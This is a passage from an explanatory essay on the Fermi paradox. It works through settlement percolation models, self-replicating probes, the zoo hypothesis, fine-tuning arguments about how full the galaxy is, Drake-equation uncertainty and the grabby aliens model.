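| 45 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 185 | 0.015 |

If P is a third, ships with a range of 30 light years could not fill the galaxy, but ships with a range of 36 could. Any value of P below the threshold could explain a silent galaxy, but every civilisation would have to stay below the threshold, even as its ships improved. Landis does not assume that all colonies make the same choice, but he does assume that all civilisations have roughly the same P and the same range.

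### How the gaps fill

Wiley tested what happens if colonies can die or change their minds. With six neighbours and P at a third, expansion in his version of the original model stopped with all the settlers enclosed. When colonies had limited lifetimes, deaths on the boundary let the trapped settlers out, and expansion continued. Giving each colony a 1% chance of changing its mind at each time step had the same effect.

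Landis argued that a civilisation that stays at home for millions of years has probably become too stable to start expanding. But the worlds bordering an unsettled gap have to stay at home for much longer than that if the gap is to last. For an even chance that none of six neighbouring worlds starts expanding within a billion years, each would have to do so only about once every nine billion years on average.

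Landis also left out the motion of the stars, which would break up the boundaries even if no colony changed. A star moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to its neighbours travels 30 light years in 300,000 years. Over a billion years, it would pass through thousands of neighbourhoods.

Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes simulations by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which most large gaps in settlement filled in, and the largest that remained was about 30 light years across. Hair and Hedman thought the Earth was very unlikely to have stayed undiscovered in such a small gap, since humans have been broadcasting for about a century. In *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018), Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi defend the idea that settlement is patchy, using a model that grew out of an analogy with the uninhabited parts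 of the Earth. The analogy is imperfect, because people have explored and mapped most of the land where nobody lives.

Astronomers could test for a small gap by searching nearby stars. If ships have a range of 30 light years and we live in a small gap, the nearest inhabited systems should be within a few dozen light years. A thorough search of the 185 or so suitable stars within 100 light years could rule this out, if it could detect civilisations that stay at home. If astronomers found several civilisations, they could also check whether they were clustered.

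### Settlements that die and start again

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues accounted for the motion of the stars and still found that settlers could leave the Earth alone. They assumed that only a fraction f of systems can be settled, which they call the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which colonists reach a habitable world but cannot live there. Settlers might be unable to cope with the local biology, for example, or might avoid planets that already have life.

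They first simulated the advance of settlement through 10,000 settleable systems, with ships that travelled at between 0.1% and 10% of light speed. They then ran 117 simulations in which settlements had limited lifetimes and ships travelled up to ten light years at 1% of light speed. If a settlement lasts for an average time T_s and can found a new one every T_l years when there are empty targets, the occupation fraction, meaning the share of settleable systems that are occupied, settles at

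X = 1 − T_l / T_s

Settlements should die out if their lifetime, T_s, is shorter than the time between launches from a settled system, T_l. If T_s is twice as long as T_l, half the settleable systems are occupied. When few systems are settleable, T_l depends mainly on how often the motion of the stars brings two of them within range of each other. The chance that a settleable system goes unvisited for a time t is e^(−Xt/T_l), where X is the fraction of settleable systems that are occupied.

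In one example, 3% of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years. By these formulas, about two thirds of the settleable systems are occupied at any time, yet Earth has roughly a 10% chance of going unvisited for a million years. In a simulation of another case, small clusters of systems kept resettling one another while the space between them stayed empty, and a system had an 89% chance of going unvisited for a million years.

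A million years is short for this purpose. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat it as a minimum, and chose it partly because of how long their simulations could run. If each million years is independent of the last, a 10% chance for one million years falls to one in ten billion for ten million years. The 89% chance falls to 31% for ten million years and about one in 100,000 for 100 million years.

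Their best reply is that we might not recognise an older visit. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks. But the settlements in the first example lasted a million years, and settlers would probably have brought other organisms with them. All known life on Earth has a common ancestor, so any organisms they brought must have died out, escaped notice or been our own ancestors.

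Alternatively, the Earth may not be settleable. The galaxy could then contain many settled systems, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that we might be able to detect technology in them. They also acknowledge that real civilisations would differ, and that the fastest-expanding ones would dominate. When settleable systems are rare, for example, settlers with twice the range meet new targets four times as often.

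Geologists could test the idea by looking for chemical and isotopic traces of past industry in old sediments, although natural events can leave similar traces. If they could rule out any settlement in the last 100 million years, both examples would become very unlikely explanations for a settleable Earth.

### Why probes are harder to stop

These limits apply much less to self-replicating probes. Kipping notes that the Aurora effect should be weaker for machines, which need raw materials rather than a world their makers can live on. If probes can use any star, they have about ten targets within ten light years, so by the percolation rule they could keep spreading even if 70% of them failed to make copies. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* adds that their makers can send them directly to chosen targets, without waiting for population pressure to drive expansion.

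Landis objected that a self-replicating probe would be much more complicated than an ordinary one, just as a car factory is more complicated than a car. Makers who wanted as much information as possible within a fixed time should therefore program it to switch to building ordinary probes after a few generations. This makes sense for them, but others might be willing to wait longer to reach every star.

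Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that wise civilisations would never build self-replicating probes, because a faulty copy might multiply out of control. Wiley replies that engineers could design the probes so that faulty copies did not work. Filling the galaxy takes about 10^11 copies, far fewer than the roughly 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime, which often cause no cancer. The comparison is loose, because crossing the galaxy in ten-light-year hops requires 10,000 copies in a row, and errors could build up. If the danger does not deter every civilisation, runaway copying could leave the galaxy more crowded with machines.

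Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes might prey on the others. Wiley points out that these predators would also have to stop and copy themselves, so they could not catch probes already moving away in other directions. They might keep one civilisation's probes out of the region behind them, but probes from another could still reach it. Kipping cites a later study in which Duncan Forgan found that predators generally make little difference to the number of probes.

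Wiley estimates the number of probes that should have reached the Solar System as

N_r = N_s × f_r × n_r × G_r

N_s is the number of societies that have ever existed, counting each colony separately. The other terms are the share of societies that send probes, the number of missions each of those sends, and the share of the galaxy's stars each mission reaches. Wiley's lowest values are 100,000 societies, a tenth of which send one mission each to 1% of the stars. Even these values give an expected 100 probes in the solar system. With only 1,000 societies and the other values unchanged, the expected number is one. Wiley's result therefore supports Tipler only if many societies have existed, or if a few sent probes to most of the galaxy.

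### Quiet expansion by AI

Ivliev, who thinks expanding civilisations might be hard to see, proposes a threshold called autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilisation reaches it when AI can run and extend its industry beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. The threshold is far beyond having a space station but far short of using all of a star's energy. After that, Ivliev expects at least some groups to send probes to other stars, both to gather information and as insurance.

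In Ivliev's example, a civilisation launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more, there will be between a million and a billion machine outposts within a few million years. These outposts would use little energy and mine and manufacture only on a small scale, so they could be far less visible than Hanson's colonisation explosion.

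A filter is still needed. Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation ever crossed the threshold anywhere from which it could have reached us. The filter would then come before self-extending industry, and quiet expansion would describe what the rare survivors do. But if the outposts were too quiet for us to find, our failure to find them would not show that nobody had crossed the threshold.

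Quiet expansion could explain the silence without a filter only if every expansion stayed quiet. Ivliev expects cautious AI to control its probes' growth and keep the power to shut them down. But a shutdown order would take 50,000 years to reach a probe 50,000 light years away, so the probes would need reliable limits built in. Hanson's argument about competition also applies. Quiet outposts leave most of their resources unused, and any group that used more would tend to outgrow the rest.

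### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that advanced civilisations know about us and avoid contact. He found the idea unpleasant, and IFLScience quotes his admission that it is "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". Open contact would refute it, but silence can't confirm it because we would also hear nothing if the galaxy were empty.

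Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2024 that civilisations are either hiding from us or extremely rare. They find the first option hard to believe because many independently evolved civilisations would have to agree on the same rules, an objection quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024). *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) likewise notes that a single civilisation could end such an agreement by breaking it.

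Hanson found it plausible that some groups would leave some places untouched as nature preserves. But he doubted they would do this almost everywhere, because they would learn less from each additional preserve, and guarding it against poachers would take substantial resources. He also thought we would notice if others had heavily colonised most of the nearby stars and spared only ours. Even a preserve the size of the galaxy would not be enough, because other galaxies look just as natural, so a common preserve would have to include all of them.

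The speed of light makes such an agreement hard to maintain. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that even the descendants of a single species would split into separate cultures once messages took a large part of a lifetime to arrive. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) modelled when groups of civilisations could share a culture. In the model, all civilisations joined a single group only if they lasted extremely long and arose close together in time, and one ancient civilisation was not enough to unite the rest.

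But agreement may not be necessary. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers cases in which one civilisation controls the region containing the Earth. Suppose the first civilisation to spread left machines around every star, programmed to protect young biospheres and stop anyone who interfered. The machines would not need to coordinate with one another. Later arrivals would have to obey whatever their own views, so the silence within the galaxy would have a single cause.

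This would work only if the first civilisation had a long enough head start. If 1,000 civilisations arose at random times over ten billion years, the average gap between them would be ten million years. The first would then have about a 90% chance of a head start of at least a million years, enough to cross the galaxy at a tenth of light speed. With a million civilisations, the average gap would be only 10,000 years, and the first would almost certainly meet rivals before it got far. The machines would also have to keep following their original instructions for a very long time, which is possible only if they copy themselves as reliably as Wiley expects.

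A first arrival also cannot easily explain why other galaxies look natural. Each could have its own first civilisation, acting independently of the others unless one had spread between galaxies. If 1,000 galaxies each had one, there would be even a 5% chance of all the galaxies looking untouched only if each civilisation had no more than about a 3 in 1,000 chance of making visible changes.

*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) notes that zoo hypotheses make no real testable predictions if the civilisations are powerful enough. Crawford suggests in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that finding many planets with rich biospheres but no technology would hint at a zoo, though a filter between complex life and technology would produce the same pattern. Sending human probes to other stars would be a better test, since the civilisations maintaining the zoo would have to stop the probes,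 deceive them or let them see what was there.

### Searching the Solar System

Searching the Solar System for artefacts is the most direct test of quiet expansion and of whether probes have ever come here. Because artefacts can outlast their makers, they could reveal far more civilisations than signals could. In Crawford's example, one civilisation arises each year and lasts for 1,000 years, so about 1,000 exist now, but about ten billion have existed over the galaxy's history.

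A search doesn't have to be very thorough to provide evidence against large numbers of probes. If there were 100 in the Solar System and astronomers had a 5% chance of finding each one, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If there were only one, they would probably miss it, especially if it was small or hidden. Finding an alien probe would show that a civilization had reached the Solar System, but not whether that civilization still existed or had spread throughout the galaxy.

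Debris could reveal even civilisations that hide or never leave their home system. Alexey Arkhipov suggested in the 1990s that any society with a large space industry would produce clouds of waste. Starlight would push the smallest grains into interstellar space, and some would drift into the Solar System. Crawford thinks even civilisations that kept the Earth under quarantine might be unable to stop the grains, and proposes searching soil from the Moon and planets for specks of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Researchers would have to rule out natural minerals and contamination from human spacecraft. If they found nothing, the limit on the number of civilisations would depend on how much debris each probably produced and how much of it would survive the journey.

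## How much fine-tuning a thinly inhabited galaxy needs

Slow, patchy or quiet settlement would leave the galaxy with some civilisations, but not many. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) argue that, a priori, a galaxy is probably almost empty or almost full, and that anything in between requires fine-tuning. The optimists in the title are people who expect the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) to succeed.

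The idea comes from a thought experiment that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1968. You have a jar of an unknown chemical and a long row of beakers of water. Before trying any of them, you should expect the chemical to dissolve in nearly all the beakers or in hardly any. It would dissolve in about half of them only if small temperature differences across the room happened to change the outcome. Kipping and Lewis apply the same reasoning to planets and the appearance of technology.

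### Balancing births and deaths

Suppose a fraction F of the galaxy's suitable planets have a civilisation at a given time. Each empty planet has a chance b per year of gaining one, and each civilisation has a chance d per year of ending. If the number of civilisations is steady, births balance deaths:

b(1 − F) = dF

Writing r for the ratio b/d and rearranging gives the occupation fraction:

F = r / (1 + r)

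The ratio r is the average lifetime of a civilisation divided by the average wait for one to appear on an empty planet. If the wait is ten billion years and civilisations last a million, r is 10^-4 and about one planet in 10,000 is occupied. The fraction of planets occupied, F, is almost equal to r while r is small, but levels off just below 1 when r is large, because few empty planets are left. At r = 15, 94% of planets are occupied.

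Nobody knows r even roughly, so Kipping and Lewis give it a log-uniform prior. Multiplying r by ten changes F a lot when F is near one half, but hardly at all when F is close to 0 or 1. The probability density of F therefore piles up at the two ends, in proportion to

1 / (F(1 − F))

Statisticians call this the Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932. Suppose r can lie anywhere from 10^-10 to 10^10. The galaxy is between 10% and 90% full only if r is between 1/9 and 9. That range covers 1.9 of the 20 factors of ten, so its probability is just under 10%. The remaining probability is split equally between a galaxy less than 10% full and one more than 90% full.

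A full galaxy conflicts with what we see, because nobody has found convincing evidence of technology elsewhere and the Earth lacked even multicellular life for most of its history. Kipping and Lewis therefore rule out values of r well above 1. They add that modern surveys look at 1,000 to 10,000 targets, so even the larger ones can expect to find someone only if r is well above 10^-4. An optimist about these surveys therefore needs r to fall between about 10^-4 and 1.

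### How narrow the corridor is

The corridor spans four orders of magnitude. Whether that is narrow depends on how small r could be, and Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit. If the prior is uniform in log r from 10^-L to 1, the corridor holds 4/L of the probability. With a lower limit of 10^-10 this is 40%, too large a share to count as fine-tuning. With a limit of 10^-100 it is 4%.

The corridor is also narrower than an explanation of the silence requires, because it covers only galaxies in which a survey of 10,000 stars would find a civilisation. With Totani's 10^10 habitable planets, an r of 10^-8 would give the galaxy about 100 civilisations at a time, and the survey would almost certainly miss them all. The expected number of civilisations stays above one as long as r is above 10^-10.

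| Lowest possible r | Share of the prior between 10^-4 and 1 | Share between 10^-10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 40% | 100% |
| 10^-20 | 20% | 50% |
| 10^-40 | 10% | 25% |
| 10^-100 | 4% | 10% |
| 10^-1,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

Even a 4% chance is much higher than the chance that another civilisation set out too recently to have reached us, which was about one in 5,000. For the corridor to be that improbable, the lower limit would have to be 10^-20,000.

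Chemistry might suggest a low value for r, but not a true lower limit. On Totani's figures, a specified RNA chain of 40 units forms by chance on about one habitable planet in 10^38. If every such planet went on to produce a civilisation that lasted for a hundredth of the planet's habitable life, r would be about 10^-40, and the corridor would hold 10% of the prior. The value of r could be even lower if life needs a longer chain or several improbable steps after it.

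Our own existence might set a lower limit on r. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* counts humanity as one success. If the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of at least one existing would be under 5%, so the paper rules out lower values. With 10^21 habitable planets, this puts r above about 5 × 10^-23, and the corridor then holds 18%.

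Kipping and Lewis reject limits of this kind because of the observation selection effect, since the universe seems to be much larger than the part we can see. If there are 10^100 stars, as in Totani's example, counting all of them lowers the limit to around 10^-100, and the corridor's share drops back to about 4%. Strangely, the odds of hearing from a nearby star then depend on how many stars lie beyond the horizon, but only because lowering the limit of a log-uniform prior leaves less probability for the corridor.

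*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) shows that a log-uniform prior can make other intelligent life too improbable for any discovery to establish. The observable universe has a finite number of possible states, which suggests that the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet is at least 10 to the power of −10^122. A log-uniform prior down to that limit puts the chance of other intelligent life in the observable universe at about 10^-122. Any apparent discovery would then be more likely to be a hoax or a hallucination.

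Lacki suggests starting from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If n independent conditions each have an even chance of holding, the probability that all of them hold is 2^-n, or about one in 1,000 for ten conditions and one in 10^30 for a hundred. Lacki's log log prior gives each factor of ten in n roughly the same weight. With a lower limit based on the number of possible genomes, this prior implies an 18% chance that others exist in the observable universe. Other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%.

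With Lacki's prior for r and a lower limit of 10^-100, the corridor holds 43% of the probability instead of 4%. Even with the lower limit from physics, it holds about 0.8%. So the case for fine-tuning depends on the shape of the prior as well as its lower limit, and we have little evidence about either.

We know something about the two quantities that make up r. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological civilisation. If that is typical, and civilisations last 10,000 years, r is about 2 × 10^-6 and the galaxy has some 20,000 civilisations at a time, few enough for current surveys to miss. None of these numbers looks contrived. The assumption that the Earth is typical is the weak point, because of the observation selection effect.

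### Ways around the argument

Even a much larger survey would be unlikely to find a civilisation if r is very small. Kipping and Lewis calculate that going from 10,000 stars to all 10^11 in the galaxy would make success ten million times more likely. The chance would still be only 10^-19 if r is 10^-30, whereas the same survey should find about ten civilisations if r is 10^-10.

The galaxy might also not have reached a steady state. Starting from an empty galaxy, F approaches its final value over a time of about 1/(b + d), so the steady-state value is a good approximation if civilisations are short-lived compared with the galaxy. If they instead last indefinitely but appear on a given planet only once every 10^14 years, one planet in 10,000 would be occupied after ten billion years, even though the galaxy would eventually fill up. Births and deaths then no longer need to be in a particular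 ratio, but the birth rate must still fall within a range of about four factors of ten for the occupied share to be between one in 10,000 and roughly one half.

If civilisations spread, more fine-tuning is needed. Kipping and Lewis note that settlers would fill the galaxy in less than about a billion years, so we would have to be living during a fairly brief transition. Spreading also changes the steady state, because an empty planet fills faster when its neighbours are occupied, so b is no longer constant. In the settlement model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the occupied share is 1 − T_l/T_s, where T_s is how long a settlement lasts and T_l is the time between launches. For between 0.01% and 10% of sites to be occupied, T_s must be between 1.0001 and 1.11 times T_l. That range spans less than a twentieth of an order of magnitude, whereas r can vary over three orders of magnitude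 and give the same range of occupation. A galaxy that stays thinly settled because colonies keep dying out therefore needs much more tuning than one where civilisations are rare and do not spread.

Differences between planets might also remove the need for fine-tuning. If half the beakers contained acid, for example, the chemical could easily dissolve in half of them. Kipping and Lewis reply that even widely varying conditions may not include the point where the outcome changes, since nobody knows where that point is. This is fair, but the more widely conditions vary, the more likely they are to include it. If r varies between planets by ten orders of magnitude, and that range could equally well lie anywhere within a hundred orders of magnitude, the chance that it includes r = 1 is about 10%.

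Variation between planets can also limit how full the galaxy gets. On Stern and Gerya's figures, fewer than 0.2% of habitable planets have oceans, continents and lasting plate tectonics. If civilisations need all three, the other planets would stay empty however large r is on the suitable ones, and high values of r would give a thinly inhabited galaxy instead of a crowded one. But the Earth is one of the suitable planets and had no civilisation for billions of years, so r could be large only if civilisations typically last for billions of years too.

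Kipping and Lewis also consider how the galaxy or the universe could be nearly full. One possibility is that no technology advances far beyond ours, so even a crowded galaxy would look natural, but they call this contrived. They take more seriously the possibility that other civilizations have filled most of the universe but have not reached our region. Kipping later noted that the fine-tuning argument does not carry over directly to this case if a full region leaves no room for observers. Kipping and Lewis are pessimistic only about technological life, because a galaxy full of microbes would fit everything we have seen.

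### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The ratio r combines many unknowns, and most people who estimate the number of civilisations guess each one and multiply. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this method makes the silence look paradoxical. Using a single best guess for each term of the Drake equation treats every term as if it were known exactly, so the product may be a large number of civilisations even though nobody has good reason to expect that many.

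"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. All we know about each factor is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be e^-100, or about 4 in 10^44.

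Drawing each factor at random from its range and multiplying them, many times over, still gives an average of 100 civilisations, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. If just three of the nine factors are 0.02 instead of 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 0.8. A few draws with very high products keep the average up, while half of all draws give fewer than about nine civilisations.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates. Published figures for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. The team drew a value for each term of the Drake equation at random from the literature and multiplied the values together. The median product was again 100, but 30% of the products were below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They put the chance that we are alone in the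 observable universe at 10%.

They also made their own estimates of how uncertain each term is:

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those on which life starts | from nearly all to almost none |
| Share of those that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
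| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The model uses log-uniform priors for every term except the origin of life, for which it assumes a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations is 27 million, and the median is 0.32. The model gives a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

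These are probabilities before anyone looks at the sky. The effect of looking depends on what one counts as the observation:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
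| No lasting settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The absence of settlers raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy much more than radio silence from nearby stars, which barely changes it. The last row assumes that civilisations reliably spread and that we would notice them. Sandberg and colleagues give a formula that allows for a shared failure, such as interstellar travel being impossible for everyone. Applied to the last row, a 10% chance of such a failure lowers the probability that we are alone from 99.6% to about 90%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about two thirds.

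This model also disagrees with Kipping and Lewis about the middle case. If life starts on nearly every habitable planet, the middle values of the other terms multiply to about 3,000 civilisations, or one for every three million of Totani's planets. The model gives a 48% chance that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is at least one, and most of that probability belongs to galaxies as thinly inhabited as this. The terms need only be somewhat small to produce such a galaxy. It is therefore quite likely to begin with, and becomes unlikely only when we take the absence of settlers into account.

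### How much the origin of life decides

The result depends mainly on the term for the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues set all the other terms to the most optimistic values in the literature, the chance that we are alone was still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe. They justify the term's enormous range by noting that nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet has, or how fast life forms in it. The amount of material alone could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, and they use 200 orders of magnitude as a reference value for the total uncertainty.

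Critics can reasonably ask why the range should be that wide. The table keeps the median at one origin per planet and changes only the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation (factors of ten) | Chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10^10 | Chance that it starts on fewer than one in 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.001% |

If the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude, which still covers a range of about 20, the origin of life would give little reason to expect an empty galaxy and almost none to expect an empty universe. Sandberg and colleagues find that their conclusion is much less sensitive to the median than to the standard deviation, since raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect.

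The method is also lopsided because the share of planets with life can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small. Adding uncertainty therefore mostly adds very low values. Suppose chemists suggest a second route to life but don't know how well it works. A new route can only make life more common, but a modeller who responds by widening the whole range may calculate a higher chance that we are alone.

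*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* raises a different objection, that Sandberg and colleagues ignore the one civilisation we know about. Its version of their model starts with slightly different figures, a 48% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Removing every case with fewer than 0.051 expected civilisations in the observable universe lowers these to 32% and 2.4%. The second figure drops much more because, in most cases where we are alone in the observable universe, the expected number of civilisations there is far below the cut-off. Like the limit on r, this cut-off removes too many cases if the universe extends far beyond what we can see.

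Sandberg and colleagues say they have dissolved the paradox, and in one sense they have, because if we never had good reason to expect other civilisations, their absence does not conflict with anything we knew. But an empty galaxy still has a cause, and if the cause is a very improbable origin of life, that is a Great Filter. The paper shows why such a filter need not have surprised us, and gives a reason to look for it in the past. Learning that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy changes the least certain term most. The median share of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10^-38, while the median lifetime of civilisations stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues note that this pattern could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude.

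### A continuum of solutions

One can ask how many combinations of assumptions would make the silence unsurprising, rather than how likely an empty galaxy is. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, November 2026) takes this approach, varying eight unknowns together. In the model, a habitable planet passes through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which it sends and receives signals. Four of the unknowns are the average lengths of these stages, three are the chances of falling back to an earlier stage, and the last is how much more dangerous small, dim stars are to life.

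For each combination, Spahn and Teufl calculated an upper limit on the probability that a signal from within 500 light years has reached the Earth in the past 65 years. They counted the combination as a solution if that limit was 5% or less. When 10% of stars had a habitable planet, 45% of 100,000 random combinations were solutions. When 60% of stars had one, the median probability of contact was only about 42%.

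The solutions formed a continuum rather than separate groups, such as one in which life starts late and another in which civilisations die young. Along it, a change in one unknown could make up for a change in another. In solutions where life started quickly, for instance, primitive life tended to last longer. Solutions existed for every Space Age length in the study, but in all of them a planet took at least about a billion years on average to reach that stage.

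This counts against the idea that a quiet sky requires some quantity to have a precise value. If nearly half the combinations work, little tuning is needed. However, the lack of groups partly results from the method. The chance of contact depends on several rates and durations together, so many combinations of them give the same low result. The contact probabilities were concentrated near 0 and 1, much as F is with the Haldane prior. In both cases, the unknowns span many orders of magnitude and the result cannot exceed 1.

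Spahn and Teufl call the ranges they chose arbitrary. They let the Space Age last from 10 to 10,000 years, which excludes long-lived civilisations. If planets take about as long as the Earth did to reach the Space Age, the median probability of contact is below 1% when 10% of stars have a habitable planet, and about 5% when 60% do. A larger detection radius would raise these figures, because the number of stars within range grows with the cube of the radius.

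The study also explains only the lack of signals. About two million stars lie within 500 light years, and if one in ten has a habitable planet, there are about 200,000 such planets. A 5% chance of contact then means roughly one active civilisation per four million habitable planets, or about 2,400 in the whole galaxy. If each lasts 1,000 years, more than two must arise every year, or about 24 billion over ten billion years. The chance that none of them expanded is at least 5% only if each one's chance of expanding was no more than about one in eight billion. A galaxy with few enough civilisations to explain the lack of radio signals can therefore still need an extremely reliable barrier to settlement.

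### How far the answer moves

*Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026) shows how much the probability that we are alone depends on the starting assumptions. In October 2026, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, simulated two million universes and compared them with four observations: the timing of life on Earth, and the lack of visible settlers, of galaxies whose starlight someone is collecting, and of radio signals. On Claude's own assumptions, there is a 73% chance that the Milky Way has no other civilisation and that none is on its way from another galaxy. On the assumptions behind other well-known views, the figure ranges from 13% to 94%.

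The observations firmly rule out only one possibility, that someone has settled the galaxy in a way we could not miss. Its probability fell from 36% to less than 1%. The probability that we are alone rose from 47% to 73%, almost exactly the result of removing the ruled-out possibility and rescaling the others to total 100%. When Claude repeated the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions, the typical probability that we are alone was 56%, and nine in ten results were between 26% and 78%.

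The result depends more on how Claude treats our own existence as evidence than on any of its other assumptions. The 73% chance that we are alone assumes that our existence is uninformative. Under the self-sampling assumption, that chance falls to 54%, and the chance that others exist but never spread rises from 16% to 45%. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are alone is below 1%.

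## Expanding civilisations that have not yet reached us

If one galaxy in a thousand had produced a civilisation that expanded, there would be a 99.9% chance that ours had not. The absence of aliens in our galaxy would then need little explanation, even though the observable universe would contain more than a hundred million such civilisations. But if civilisations can cross between galaxies, we have to explain why none has reached us from any of the galaxies within range.

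### The cost of crossing between galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy the probes could still reach. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of range, so faster probes can reach more of them. In their design, a fixed launcher such as an electromagnetic gun accelerates each probe, which carries a rocket only for slowing down. The part that copies itself, including its AI, weighs 30 grams.

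| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (% of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that a swarm of solar collectors surrounds the Sun and turns a third of its output into useful energy. Automated mines would build the swarm from the planet Mercury, and each new batch of collectors would power more mining. At this exponential rate, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years. If the self-copying part had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, collecting the energy would take between about 900 and 11,000 years, still far shorter than the journey.

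Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. A dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. They calculate that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive, which they round up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion per galaxy. Slower probes would be more likely to survive, because only larger grains could destroy them.

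If humans could send probes to other galaxies, other civilisations could have done so already. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. At 99% of light speed and with a start five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. Even in the slower case, the chance that no probes would have reached us is at least 5% only if no more than about one galaxy in 860,000 had launched them by two billion years ago.

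### Bubbles of settled space

To work out how much of the universe such civilisations would have filled by now, Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, borrowed the mathematics of phase transitions. When water boils, bubbles of steam appear at random places, grow and merge. In Olson's model, expanding civilisations likewise appear at random and spread outward as spheres. In the simplest version, the share of space that nobody has reached by time t is

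g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear per unit volume at time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them would reach by time t. The integral is the expected number of civilisations that could have reached a particular place, so this is the formula e^(−qN) again, applied to the whole universe.

In Olson's standard example, probes travel at half the speed of light, and civilisations visibly alter each region 100 million years after the probes arrive. About one new civilisation appears every billion years in a volume equal to 100 cubes, each a billion light years on a side. By now, civilisations have filled about 88% of the universe. Observers in more than 99% of the places still empty could see an altered region. We see none, which is strong evidence against this version.

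But faster expansion could fill more of the universe and still be harder to see. In another example, probes travel at 94% of light speed, visible changes take 800 million years to appear, and civilisations arise half as often. They fill 98.8% of the universe, but their work is visible from only 2.5% of the rest. The visible frontier trails the probes, and space expands during the delay. Early on, this makes the frontier advance faster than light, so nobody can see it before it arrives, although the probes never exceed light speed. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson concluded that expanding civilisations might be present but unobservable, or might not exist at all.

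### The three numbers in the grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) simplified Olson's approach and added hard steps. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. It calls all other civilisations quiet. The chance that a grabby civilisation has started in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)^n, if no other has taken the region first. The model's three unknowns are the power n, the timescale k and the speed of expansion.

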